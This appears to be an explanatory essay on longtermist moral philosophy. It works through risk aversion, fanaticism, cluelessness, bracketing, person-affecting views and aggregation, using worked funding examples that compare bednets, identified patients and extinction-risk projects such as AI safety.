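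Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* applies this kind of caution to a birdwatcher choosing between two reserves. One offers ten new species for certain, while the other offers a 60% chance of 20 and a 40% chance of none. The second has an expected value of 12 species, but weighting the 60% chance by *r*(*p*) = *p*² reduces its value to 0.36 × 20, or 7.2, so the cautious birdwatcher chooses the first.

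Humanity's future can be simplified in the same way to three outcomes, which are painless extinction (value 0), a trillion happy lives (1) and a trillion miserable lives (−1). If survival brings a 70% chance of the happy future and a 30% chance of the miserable one, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Its risk-weighted value is −1 + 0.7² × 2 = −0.02, slightly worse than extinction. Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that theories of this kind do not always favour longtermist projects and sometimes favour hastening extinction. He expects many readers to see this as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind longtermism, but takes no side himself.

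The argument is weaker when applied to the choices funders really face. Nobody can choose between certain extinction and certain survival, only change the odds a little. If the risk of extinction is 20% and survival again has a 70% chance of being happy, the risk-weighted value is

−1 + (chance of avoiding misery)² + (chance of happiness)² = −1 + 0.76² + 0.56² = −0.109

Cutting the extinction risk to 19% raises this to −0.105, so even the cautious funder should do it. With this function, preventing extinction does harm only if a surviving future has less than about a 59% chance of being happy. The threshold under expected value is 50%, so caution changes the decision only if a funder is already quite pessimistic about the future.

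*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* adds that our actions may affect how willing future people are to take risks, so we can't simply defer to their attitudes. It also suggests that someone worried about a miserable future might do better to try to prevent the misery than to end humanity. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want us to maximise expected value over a long series of choices. This argument is more persuasive for separate choices, such as which clinics to fund, than for extinction, because humanity has only one future and bad luck can't average out.

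Buchak's theory doesn't prevent fanaticism either. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10²⁴ lives is worth only one life, but the same chance of 10³⁰ lives is worth a million. Any risk function that gives some weight to every positive probability has the same problem, unless utility is bounded.

### Is preventing extinction like voting?

The total risk of extinction may be several per cent, and nobody would ignore that chance of a bridge collapsing. But the chance that a particular donation prevents extinction is far smaller. The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumed figures, which include only a 0.1% risk from AI this century.

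| Programme | Total cost | Chance that the whole programme prevents extinction | Chance for a $10 million share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 36 trillion |
| Pandemic preparedness | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 55 billion |
| AI safety and policy | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

If the risk from AI is 10%, and money is just as effective at reducing it, the chances in the last row rise to 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

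EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks with voting. Suppose one vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make each of 300 million citizens $100 better off. The vote is then worth $3,000 to the country in expectation. A voter who ignored chances below one in a million would stay home, and if all the candidate's supporters did the same, the candidate would certainly lose.

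Donors can face the same conflict. A million people giving $1,000 each could pay for the whole AI programme in the table. Each would have a 1-in-100-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and together they would have a 1-in-100,000 chance. Under a rule that ignores probabilities below one in a million, each donor should keep the money even though the group should give it. Maximising expected value avoids this conflict because the expected values of the individual donations add up to that of the joint effort.

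Ignoring very improbable outcomes is different from ignoring very small chances of making a difference. Pascal's thousand quadrillion happy days are almost impossible whether or not he pays, so a rule against improbable outcomes excludes them. Humanity's extinction and survival may both be fairly likely, so someone who follows that rule still has reason to care about a donation that shifts the odds between them. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), Kosonen similarly argues that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism. But the rule could exclude the largest estimates of the future if they depend on an extremely unlikely outcome, such as settling whole galaxies.

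If every tiny shift in probability counts, effects on the long-term future can decide even trivial choices. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint, appealing to the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect humanity's long-term future. The stranger doesn't have to claim magical powers, because the future really might be vast. The best reply is probably that the price of a pint could do more for the future elsewhere, for instance as a donation to AI safety. This gives Pascal's descendant a reason to refuse, but he would still be deciding how to spend the money by its effect on the long-term future.

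The comparison with voting is also limited, because voters together are certain to decide an election, whereas all the donors to a programme together may achieve nothing. On the figures in the table, even the complete asteroid programme has only a 1-in-300-billion chance of preventing extinction, so the extinction argument for it remains fanatical even when donations are pooled. Detecting asteroids might still be worthwhile because smaller impacts could kill millions. The case for AI work depends much less on small probabilities, provided the risk is as high as many experts think and the work does reduce it.

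Some arguments for prioritizing extinction risk don't depend on tiny probabilities. Shulman and Thornley estimate that their $400 billion package would have at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. The effect of a near AI transition on slow projects likewise depends on probabilities of several per cent a year. For anyone who counts only people alive today, at most about eight billion lives are at stake, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them all is worth less than a hundredth of one life.

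## What follows if long-run effects cannot be predicted?

The longtermist calculations so far assume that we can tell, at least roughly, how an action today changes the far future. A critic might object that the effects will fade because later events will undo whatever we achieve. A hazard rate accounts for this by shrinking the long-run benefit, which may still be large. A critic might instead object that the effects will last but nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad, in which case there may be no long-run benefit to count.

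### How long must an effect last?

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney tests the first doubt with the earlier comparison, in which $1 million buys either about 10,000 years of healthy life through public health programmes or a slightly better chance that civilisation survives until 3022.

To estimate how much a million dollars could improve humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise that chance by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for the whole period. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so he assumes it would raise the chance by two trillionths of a percentage point (2 × 10⁻¹⁴). He thinks this estimate is far too low and uses it to make the test hard.

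After 3022, each year brings a chance *r* of an event that makes the project's success irrelevant. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or aliens or a new intelligent species might have taken our place if we had died out. The chance that no such event has happened after *t* years is *e*^(−rt), so

Project's value = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × the sum, over all years, of civilisation's value in that year × e^(−rt)

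Suppose first that people stay on Earth and together live six billion years of healthy life annually, about as much as today. Each year that the project's effect lasts is worth 0.00012 years of healthy life, or about an hour. To match the health programmes, the effect must last 83 million years on average, which requires *r* to be below about 1.2 in 100 million.

Now suppose people start settling other stars in 3022, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people at each star. They fill a growing sphere, so the number of stars they reach rises with the cube of time. While they are filling the Milky Way, dividing *r* by ten multiplies the project's value by about 10,000. The project is the better choice if *r* is below 0.0135% a year, the limit of about 1.3% a century mentioned earlier.

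| Yearly chance of a cancelling event | Years of healthy life from $1 million, Earth only | With space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.01% | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 0.001% | 12 | 330 million |
| 0.0001% | 120 | 470 billion |

At Stern's 0.1% a year, the health programmes win in both columns. At Ng's 0.01%, the project wins only with space settlement.

The Earth-only result depends heavily on Tarsney's guess about what the money achieves. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI imply that $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. If that gain lasted until 3022, the project would win even without space settlement, as long as *r* was below 0.6% a year.

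Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about *r* and about settlement. He thinks it would be overconfident to give settlement less than a 1-in-1,000 chance, or to give less than a 1-in-1,000 chance that *r* would then be one in a million or lower. Multiplying these two probabilities gives a one-in-a-million chance of at least 470 billion years of healthy life, or 470,000 years in expectation, which is 47 times what the health programmes achieve.

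Tarsney also considers a one-in-a-million chance that settlers surround stars with computers running happy simulated minds. This raises the expected total to more than 10¹⁵ years, nearly all of it from a one-in-a-trillion combination of assumptions. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the probability of this scenario might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident. He concludes that longtermism survives this test for people who maximise expected value, but on cautious assumptions it may survive only by relying on the tiny probabilities that critics of fanaticism want to ignore.

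### A boy in the Danube

A reform can disappear within decades and still have permanent side effects. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells a story in which the priest Johann Kühberger told his successor that he had once saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

Even small acts can affect who exists. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and they delay others. A few seconds are enough to change which child a couple conceives that day. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

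The good and bad side effects are unlikely to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will be about 80 units from zero on average. With a million effects, it will be about 800 units from zero. The side effects therefore almost certainly matter more than the old lady's safe crossing.

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used the unpredictability of long-run effects to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) summarizes his argument as follows. We can foresee only a tiny fraction of an act's consequences, so if only actual consequences count, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But we obviously can tell, so consequentialism must be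 false.

Greaves answers that we should judge acts by their expected consequences. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two possibilities deserve equal probability, so they cancel out when we compare the expected value of helping with that of not helping. She calls this "simple cluelessness" and thinks it is harmless.

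This answer relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that our evidence doesn't distinguish. Lenman rejects the principle, which can contradict itself. When someone takes a book from a shelf you can't see, the chance that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten colours. Greaves agrees that the principle fails as a general rule, but says that some restricted version must be right, because doctors and scientists rely on one whenever they interpret a medical trial. The principle seems safe to apply in the old lady's case, since each story has an exact counterpart.

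Others reject Lenman's argument for different reasons. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't trace the results of each act. An online essay that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that distant consequences could matter even if nobody could predict them.

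### When the reasons point both ways

Bednets raise a harder problem, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. We have specific reasons to expect bednets to have good long-run effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no agreed way to weigh them.

If fewer children die, the population may grow, but parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. Mogensen reports that the Gates Foundation expects saving children to reduce the population, while several studies find that births fall by less than deaths do. It is unclear whether a larger population would be better, since more people put more strain on land and wildlife but also produce more inventions. Free bed nets from foreign donors might even weaken the pressure on governments to provide good health care. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot assume that they cancel out.

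*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) denies that Greaves can separate simple from complex cases, and argues that the problem is worse than she believes.

Mogensen suggests that when evidence is this mixed, a reasonable person should hold a range of probabilities instead of choosing one. He considers a rule called maximality, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the range.

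Suppose the foundation in the opening example can spend its $10 million on bednets, saving 2,500 lives, or on granting about 1,300 wishes to seriously ill children at $7,500 each. To keep the sum simple, count only lives saved. Bednets might also change the chance of human extinction, by up to 1 in 10 billion in either direction, compared with granting the wishes. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figure, the comparison looks like this:

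| Effect of choosing bednets on the chance of extinction | Future lives | Bednets' total advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1 in 10 billion | −10,000 | −7,500 |
| None | 0 | +2,500 |
| Lowers it by 1 in 10 billion | +10,000 | +12,500 |

A funder whose single best guess is "no effect" on extinction should buy bednets. If the funder considers the whole range of possible effects, bednets are better at one end and granting wishes is better at the other, so maximality permits either. A small improvement to one option would not settle the choice, as it would if the two were tied. If the same money saved 3,000 children instead of 2,500, bednets would still be better at one end of the range and worse at the other. They would be better across the whole range only if the possible effect on the probability of extinction were smaller than 1 in 40 billion.

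Moving the money to reducing extinction risk may not help. Suppose an AI safety project could lower the risk by up to 1 in 10 million or raise it by up to 1 in 100 million, perhaps by helping companies build more powerful systems sooner. Its expected value ranges from ten million lives saved to one million lost, so again neither option is better. Mogensen expects long-term projects to have this problem because there is so little evidence that they work.

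He presents this as a challenge, not a refutation. He can't prove that the range should be so wide, and he says he is inclined to believe that the usual charity rankings are right. But he lacks a convincing decision theory that supports them and still takes the uncertainty seriously.

### What does it cost to refuse a best guess?

Using a range of probabilities instead of a single one can lead people to turn down a guaranteed gain. Mogensen discusses an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which someone is offered two bets in quick succession. The first wins $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5. But if your probability for the claim runs from 10% to 90%, the expected value of each bet runs from −$7.50 to $12.50, so maximality lets you refuse both, one after the other. Someone with a single probability would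 always accept at least one of them.

A range of probabilities also needs limits. In the bednet example, bednets are clearly ahead if the limit is 1 in 50 billion but not if it is 1 in 30 billion, and no evidence favours either limit. Carr (2019) argues in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* that ranges are therefore open to the charge of arbitrariness they were meant to avoid. She prefers to treat the problem as uncertainty about what to believe.

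Greaves points out that people choosing a career or deciding whether to have children also face strong reasons on both sides and have no formula for weighing them. Most people use their judgement and don't feel paralysed. However, they usually learn within a few years whether a career suits them, whereas no funder will ever learn whether bednets made extinction more likely.

### Futures nobody has thought of

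Assigning even a range of probabilities requires a list of possible outcomes, and the list may leave out the ones that matter most. Tarsney notes that most of the existential risks that worry people today were unimaginable a century ago. A funder in 1926 could not have listed engineered pathogens or an AI takeover.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that expected value must allow for outcomes we can't yet describe, and that we then can't say which strategy is better. For example, suppose a project saves a million lives on average across the outcomes a funder can list, but the funder gives a 10% probability to outcomes nobody has thought of. If the project's average effect in those cases could be anything between 20 million lives lost and 20 million saved, its total value lies between −1.1 million and 2.9 million lives.

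If DiGiovanni is right, the project is neither good, bad nor neutral in expectation. A related essay, *Should you go with your best guess?*, suggests this may be true of most attempts to improve the far future. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, which it said had received little public response and no definitive rebuttal.

*The Train to Arbitraryland*, one of several replies that appeared in 2026, objects that there is no clear line between decisions we understand well enough to trust a best guess and those we don't. For example, we would know not to press a button that was guaranteed to be catastrophic overall. No real decision is that simple, but the example suggests that cluelessness is a matter of degree, so a funder has to assess it project by project.

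*A case for ignoring unawareness* argues on practical grounds that we lose nothing by assuming DiGiovanni is wrong, because if he is right, we have no good reason to choose one action over another. He answers that we would still have other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion. These are real reasons, but they don't much help a funder choose between two honest charities that both relieve suffering.

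### Setting aside what we can't judge

DiGiovanni also co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), which would give this funder more guidance. It proposes basing decisions on the effects we can judge and setting aside, or "bracketing", the rest. In the choice between bednets and wishes, bednets clearly benefit the children who would otherwise die of malaria. Nobody can say which option is better for people in later centuries, so the funder leaves those people out of the comparison and chooses bednets, which save 2,500 more lives.

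On this view, effects we can't judge shouldn't cancel an obligation created by effects we can judge, even though the effects on later people may be far larger than the effects on the children.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes over longtermist ones, because it sets aside most of the people who would benefit from preventing extinction. But extinction would also kill everyone alive. If $10 million of AI safety work lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million, it saves 800 present people in expectation, fewer than the same money spent on bednets would. If it lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, it saves 80,000. AI safety can therefore take priority under bracketing, but only if it saves enough people alive today.

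A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the theory, doubts that it would do enough to beat the best animal welfare projects. The commenter warns that we may also be unable to judge some nearer effects that depend on unfamiliar mechanisms. That is a bigger problem for AI safety than for bednets, because researchers have measured bednets' effect on malaria many times.

The theory has two versions. The bottom-up version drops every individual for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else (Impartial Partially, 2026, *Bottom-Up Bracketing*). The top-down version looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear.

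Kollin and colleagues admit that the bottom-up version can choose an option that is worse whatever happens. Suppose a bent coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 10% to 90%. Option A gives Ann ten years of life on heads and Bob ten years on tails. Option B gives each of them four years for certain, and gives Cat one year. A always produces ten years in total, one more than B. But Ann can expect between one and nine years from A, so it is unclear whether A or B is better for her, and the same is true of Bob. The bottom-up version therefore counts only Cat and chooses B. The top-down version chooses A, because A is clearly better for all three people taken together.

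Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A, which exposes people to the same money-losing trades as the devil's tickets. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices prevents these losses. The extension does protect the funder's money, but a circular ranking still doesn't identify which of the three options is best.

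### Is survival good in expectation?

Longtermists can answer that extinction is a special case. Most social changes are easy to reverse, or would have happened later anyway, but extinction is permanent, and a civilisation that survives might last a very long time. Tarsney therefore thinks preventing extinction may have higher expected value than reforming institutions or changing social values.

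It may also be easier to tell whether a project raises or lowers the risk of extinction than to trace the effects of bednets on population and politics. Suppose a funder is confident that $10 million of AI safety work lowers the risk by at least 1 in a billion. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, that work saves at least 100,000 lives in expectation. This beats bednets across the whole range in the earlier example, where they save at most 12,500.

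This answer assumes that humanity's survival is good. Tarsney considers the possibility that civilisation will last but alternate between good and bad institutions, economic systems and moral norms. The expected value of survival might then be close to zero. He doubts this because it would take a strange coincidence for the good and bad periods to balance almost exactly.

That reply is strong if we use a single probability but weaker if we use a range, because a range can include both positive and negative values without their balancing exactly. Suppose a bad future is as harmful as a good one of the same size is valuable, and the chance that a surviving civilisation turns out well is between 40% and 80%. The value of survival is then between −20% and +60% of the value of a certainly good future. An AI safety project that would be worth ten million lives if the future were certain to be good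 is therefore worth between −2 million and +6 million, and again neither it nor bednets is better. If the lowest reasonable estimate were 55%, the project would be worth at least a million lives and would be much better than bednets.

The dispute is therefore about whether a reasonable person could put the chance of a good future below one half. Optimists can point out that most people are glad to be alive and that societies have some ability to notice and correct their mistakes. Pessimists can cite factory farming and the danger that advanced technology will make a dictatorship permanent. The answer depends heavily on whose welfare counts. Tarsney leaves animals out by assuming that their total welfare on Earth would be about the same with or without humans, but he accepts that one could argue that humans make it much better or much worse. The answer also depends on what would replace us,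 since another civilisation might use the same planets better or worse than we would.

A funder who is unsure whether survival is good could try to improve the future instead, for example by promoting better values or institutions. It may be easier to tell whether such a change is good, but harder to make it last. In Tarsney's model with space settlement, raising the yearly chance of a cancelling event from 0.01% to 0.1% cuts the value of spending $1 million from 33,000 years of healthy life to 3.4. Even a reform that improved each year as much as survival does would go from about three times as valuable as the health programmes to about 3,000 times less valuable if it were that much easier to undo.

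## Can the number of future people outweigh the claims of people alive now?

Suppose a fund can save 1,000 identifiable patients who will otherwise die this year, or spend the same money on a project that cuts the near-term risk of human extinction by one in a million. Eight billion people are alive, so the project averts 8,000 deaths in expectation. If humanity's survival would also lead to 10¹⁴ future lives, the most cautious estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use, the project adds 100 million lives in expectation. It therefore does eight times as much good as treating the patients if only living people count, and about 100,000 times as much if future people count equally.

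A funder could accept all of these numbers and still save the patients. The funder might think that creating new people has no value, however happy they would be, or might agree that the project has more value but deny that the fund has a duty to choose it.

### Making people happy or making happy people

Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* begins with a 1973 slogan from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". This is the main idea behind the person-affecting view. If a couple decide not to have a child, nobody is worse off, because there is no child to miss out on anything. The same seems true of the 10¹⁴ people who would never live if humanity died out. But their lives could contain the love, knowledge and achievement that make our own lives worth having. Thornley treats these first reactions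 as evenly balanced and looks for arguments that might decide between them.

The person-affecting view has trouble explaining why people shouldn't create miserable lives. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will live in agony and die young. If not being born deprives nobody of a happy life, it seems to spare nobody a miserable one either. A defender can answer that the life would be bad for the child. But a happy life would be good for the person living it, which seems to be a reason to create one.

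Many philosophers accept the procreation asymmetry, the common-sense view that we should not create miserable people but need not create happy ones. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) reviews the many difficulties of building this view into a complete theory that also deals sensibly with uncertainty.

Critics say the asymmetry makes extinction desirable, because it counts future misery against survival but doesn't count future happiness in its favor. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the 10¹⁴ future people would have lives not worth living. In expectation, the fund's project would then create 100,000 miserable lives and save 8,000 living people, and the happiness of the other future people would not offset the misery.

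Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, replies that adding something neutral to something bad need not give a bad result. Suppose Afryea will have a life with a welfare level of 5. By the asymmetry, adding Beom-seok with a life at level 1 doesn't make things worse. Giving them 4 each instead of 5 and 1 is an improvement, because the total is higher and the shares are equal. So it can't be worse for both to exist with 4 than for only Afryea to exist with 5, even though she has lost something and adding Beom-seok was supposed to be neutral. In the same way, adding many happy lives can offset a few miserable ones without making the world better.

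This reply creates a new problem, because adding happy people can also cancel a gain. By similar reasoning, an outcome where Afryea has 6 and Beom-seok has 1 is no better than one where Afryea exists alone with 5. Mogensen therefore thinks that people who accept the asymmetry may struggle to show that humanity's survival is better than extinction, even if every future life goes well. In the fund's case, the gain that might be cancelled is the survival of eight billion people.

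Hardly anyone with a person-affecting view would accept that. Extinction would be terrible for everyone it killed, and a defender could separate our duty to protect them from the value of adding later people. Counting only people alive now, the project is worth 8,000 lives instead of 100 million. Its advantage over treating the patients is then fairly sensitive to how many years of life each person would lose. If the patients are children with 60 years ahead of them and the average living person has 40, the project saves about five times as many years of life as treating the patients. If the danger is thirty years away, so that the average person would lose only ten years, the project saves only a third more.

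### Policies that change who is born

Longtermists can also try to improve future lives rather than add more of them. Greaves and MacAskill argue that person-affecting views do little to weaken this part of their case. If a badly designed AI system would govern a large population for millions of years, making it safer would improve life for whoever lives then.

Helping an old lady across the road can change who is born, so a policy with large effects can too. Within a few centuries, nearly everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed under a different policy. If their lives are worth living but worse than the lives other people would have had, the policy has made nobody worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

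If we are going to create one of two different groups of people, narrow person-affecting views permit us to create the worse-off group, while wide ones require us to create the better-off group. A funder with a wide view can therefore care how well people in the far future live without caring whether anyone exists then.

Thornley argues against both kinds. To test narrow views, Thornley offers a choice between creating Amy with a barely good life at level 1, creating Bobby with a wonderful life at level 100, or creating both at level 10. If only the first two options are available, a narrow view permits either. Adding the third forces it to accept something odd:

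- If creating Amy at level 1 is still permissible, we may reject an option that is better for her and also gives Bobby a good life.
- If creating both is permissible, we may make Bobby's life far worse in order to create Amy with a mediocre one.
- If only creating Bobby at level 100 is permissible, adding an option that nobody should choose has made a previously acceptable one wrong.

Thornley compares the last result to a diner who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry.

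*How to neglect the long term* (Wilkinson, 2023) raises a similar problem for whole populations. Suppose one policy gives ten billion present people lives at welfare level 100 and a trillion later people lives at level 50. Another gives the present people level 60 and a trillion different later people level 100. The second produces more total welfare, a higher average and less inequality. But the first is better for present people and worse for nobody, so someone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody can't prefer the second. Wilkinson suspects that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone has more serious drawbacks than accepting it, and that critics would do better to dispute its factual claims.

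### Do tiny chances add up against a certain death?

Future lives may have value without giving the fund a duty to choose the project. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) describes a bystander who sees an unconscious man on a railway track. She can stop the train, which will make its passengers late, or let it kill him. Most people think she must stop it however many passengers there are, even though enough small delays might add up to more harm than one death. One explanation is that we should compare people's claims individually, and that very weak claims can't combine to outweigh a very strong one.

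| Group | Number | What each person stands to gain | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | Rescue from certain death | 1,000 |
| Everyone alive | 8 billion | A one-in-a-million cut in the risk of death | 8,000 |
| Possible future people | 10¹⁴ | A one-in-a-million better chance of living at all | 100 million |

When claims are compared one person at a time, each patient's claim is far stronger than anyone else's. A one-in-a-million risk of death is about the same as the risk from cycling 35 miles, according to figures that Greaves and MacAskill cite.

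Some theories let weaker claims add up if they are serious enough, so that saving ten people from paralysis can take priority over saving one from death. To judge which claims qualify, Curran asks whether someone could reasonably refuse to bear the smaller loss to prevent someone else's larger one. She imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. He ought to cross, despite a very small chance that a car will kill him, so his claim to avoid that risk is too weak to count against the child's claim to be saved. On this view, even eight billion claims that weak can't outweigh the patients' claims.

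A defender of the project might reply that it saves about 8,000 real people, even though nobody can name them. Curran accepts this kind of reply when each person faces a separate risk, because the fund could then expect to save close to that number. But extinction kills everyone or nobody, so there is no outcome in which 8,000 people die, and the fund can be 99.9999% sure that the project will make no difference while the patients die. This point has some force as a description of what the fund could say to the patients, but it is less convincing as a reason to ignore everyone else. The fact that a disaster would kill them all at once hardly weakens their claim to protection.

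In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers a case that makes her argument look much less attractive. A government can either protect a city of ten million people from a volcano or save one patient, Donald. The volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing everyone in the city, so protecting it saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but Curran's argument favours saving Donald. She answers that we should judge programmes of disaster prevention as a whole. Natural disasters are common enough that a country preparing for many of them can expect to save lives, even if each precaution will probably make no difference. She doubts that this defence extends to the catastrophes that worry longtermists.

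It might extend to them if the risk is high. Suppose 100,000 projects like the fund's would together cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. Harry could reasonably refuse to run a one-in-ten risk of death to save a stranger, so claims of that size might be serious enough to add up. The answer would depend on whether we judge the fund's grant alone or together with the other projects, and it is unclear why the patients' lives should depend on that.

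In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects giving identified people absolute priority over people we can't identify. A government that did so would have to treat one dying patient instead of vaccinating its population, even if the vaccine would save millions. People would probably reject such a priority if they had to choose before anyone knew who would fall ill. If the choice were between treating 1,000 patients and a project that improved everyone's chance of survival by 1 in a million, each of the world's eight billion people would have only a 1 in 8 million chance of being one of the patients, so everyone would prefer the project. The patients can object that they now know the policy will let them die, even though they would have chosen it before they knew.

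Curran's objection is just as strong if we leave out future people, since it depends on how little each person gains, not on when they live. It also seems to count against the precautions that Shulman and Thornley recommend to the US government, which lower each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800.

### May a donor favour those close to home?

Most moral views allow people to give special weight to their own lives and families, but the fund has already set its money aside for other people, so this permission doesn't justify choosing the patients. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about charitable budgets, and add that even if morality limits how much we must sacrifice, what rich societies do for the future is far below that limit.

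A funder might still feel closer to the patients than to the other people the project would help. To prefer saving the patients for that reason, the funder would have to give each of them more than eight times as much weight as each of the others if only living people count, or about 100,000 times as much if future people count too. Many people care eight times as much about a neighbour as about a stranger, but caring 100,000 times as much is much harder to defend.

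Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. That seems right about personal sacrifice, since institutions have no personal lives. But governments also have special duties to their own citizens. The project would save about 330 Americans in expectation, so a US government that counted only its living citizens should treat the 1,000 patients if they were all American but choose the project if they were all foreign.

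Partiality therefore matters more when future people are left out, but it can favour either option. The project protects every donor's own children, though it lowers each child's risk by only one in a million.

### What do we owe the present poor?

In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, Hupfer worries more about a pattern of grants than about any single one. If rich donors accept longtermism, they may fund the far future every time, and people in poor countries could lose much of the help they now receive. She compares this to a law that doesn't mention a minority but gradually moves resources from it to a better-off group. After ten years, the minority might reasonably say the law had seriously harmed it.

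The comparison works best if the poor have a right to the money, for example because rich countries helped to cause their poverty. If aid is only generosity, a donor who switches causes has disappointed people but may not have wronged them. Taking medicine away from the patients would violate their rights more clearly than declining to buy it. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument doesn't justify atrocities, partly because there is nearly always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good.

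Hupfer argues that longtermists can't solve the problem by promising to avoid serious harm. If they treat such harm as always wrong, they have to give up the repeated choices that longtermism recommends. If they allow it for a large enough benefit, trillions of future lives will always justify it.

That second point is much weaker if only living people count. Few people who believe in rights think that a chance to save eight times as many people always overrides those rights. The poor also share in the project's benefits, though perhaps not enough to make up for their loss. Suppose all 1,000 patients are extremely poor, as about a tenth of the world's people are. In expectation, the project would save about 800 extremely poor people, fewer than the treatment would, and almost all its other benefits would go to people who are better off.

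### Do high stakes create a duty?

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, imagine a child who asks you to fetch her football from a shallow pond. You may refuse because it would ruin your clothes, even if her joy would outweigh your annoyance, but you must wade in if she is drowning. They think funding long-term projects is like rescuing the drowning child, because such projects do many times more good than the alternatives at little extra cost to the donor.

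Greaves and MacAskill defend a version in which we ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious rights would be violated. This version is compatible with an absolute ban on torture, or with always allowing parents to save their own child. It strongly supports the project if the ratio is 100,000 to one, but at eight to one it is less clear that the stakes are high enough to settle the matter.

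Mogensen objects that high stakes don't always create a duty. Suppose a television engineer is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match. Most people think we should rescue him however many viewers there are. Mogensen argues that enough annoyed viewers could still be worse than his pain, using a series of small steps, each of which spares many more people a slightly milder harm. If each step is an improvement, sparing enough viewers the interruption must be a better outcome than rescuing him. The stakes can therefore be as high as we like without giving us a duty to let the match continue.

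Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can have duties even when each beneficiary gains very little. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, could barely improve any particular stranger's prospects. But they acknowledge that neither person gives up a chance to save many identified people, whereas the fund would.

Mogensen thinks the non-identity problem is a more serious obstacle. He imagines Hiroko, who can conceive a blind child now or a different, sighted child next year. He grants that waiting would be better, assuming blindness lowers welfare, but argues that she might not be obliged to wait. If she is permitted to conceive now, she is presumably permitted to do so every time she faces the same choice, and enough repetitions would make the total difference in welfare arbitrarily large.

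This is possible because some reasons can justify an action without requiring it. You may break a lunch date to save a stranger at great risk to yourself, but you aren't required to attempt the rescue. If the value of happy future lives is a reason of this kind, it might permit the fund to choose the project over the patients, but it couldn't require that choice. Reasons to protect the eight billion people already alive, by contrast, can create duties.

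Greaves and MacAskill think such views would excuse too much. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. Yet governments clearly ought to act. Supporters of Mogensen's view can appeal to the harm to people already alive, but that may justify much less action than most of them want.

People who reject the project find it hard to tell 1,000 patients that they must die for a one-in-a-million chance of helping anyone else, while people who favour it find it just as hard to leave a city beneath a dangerous volcano in order to treat one man. Curran sympathises with both reactions. She thinks we must save the man on the track and are at least allowed to guard against catastrophes, but suspects that no moral theory can consistently support both judgements.
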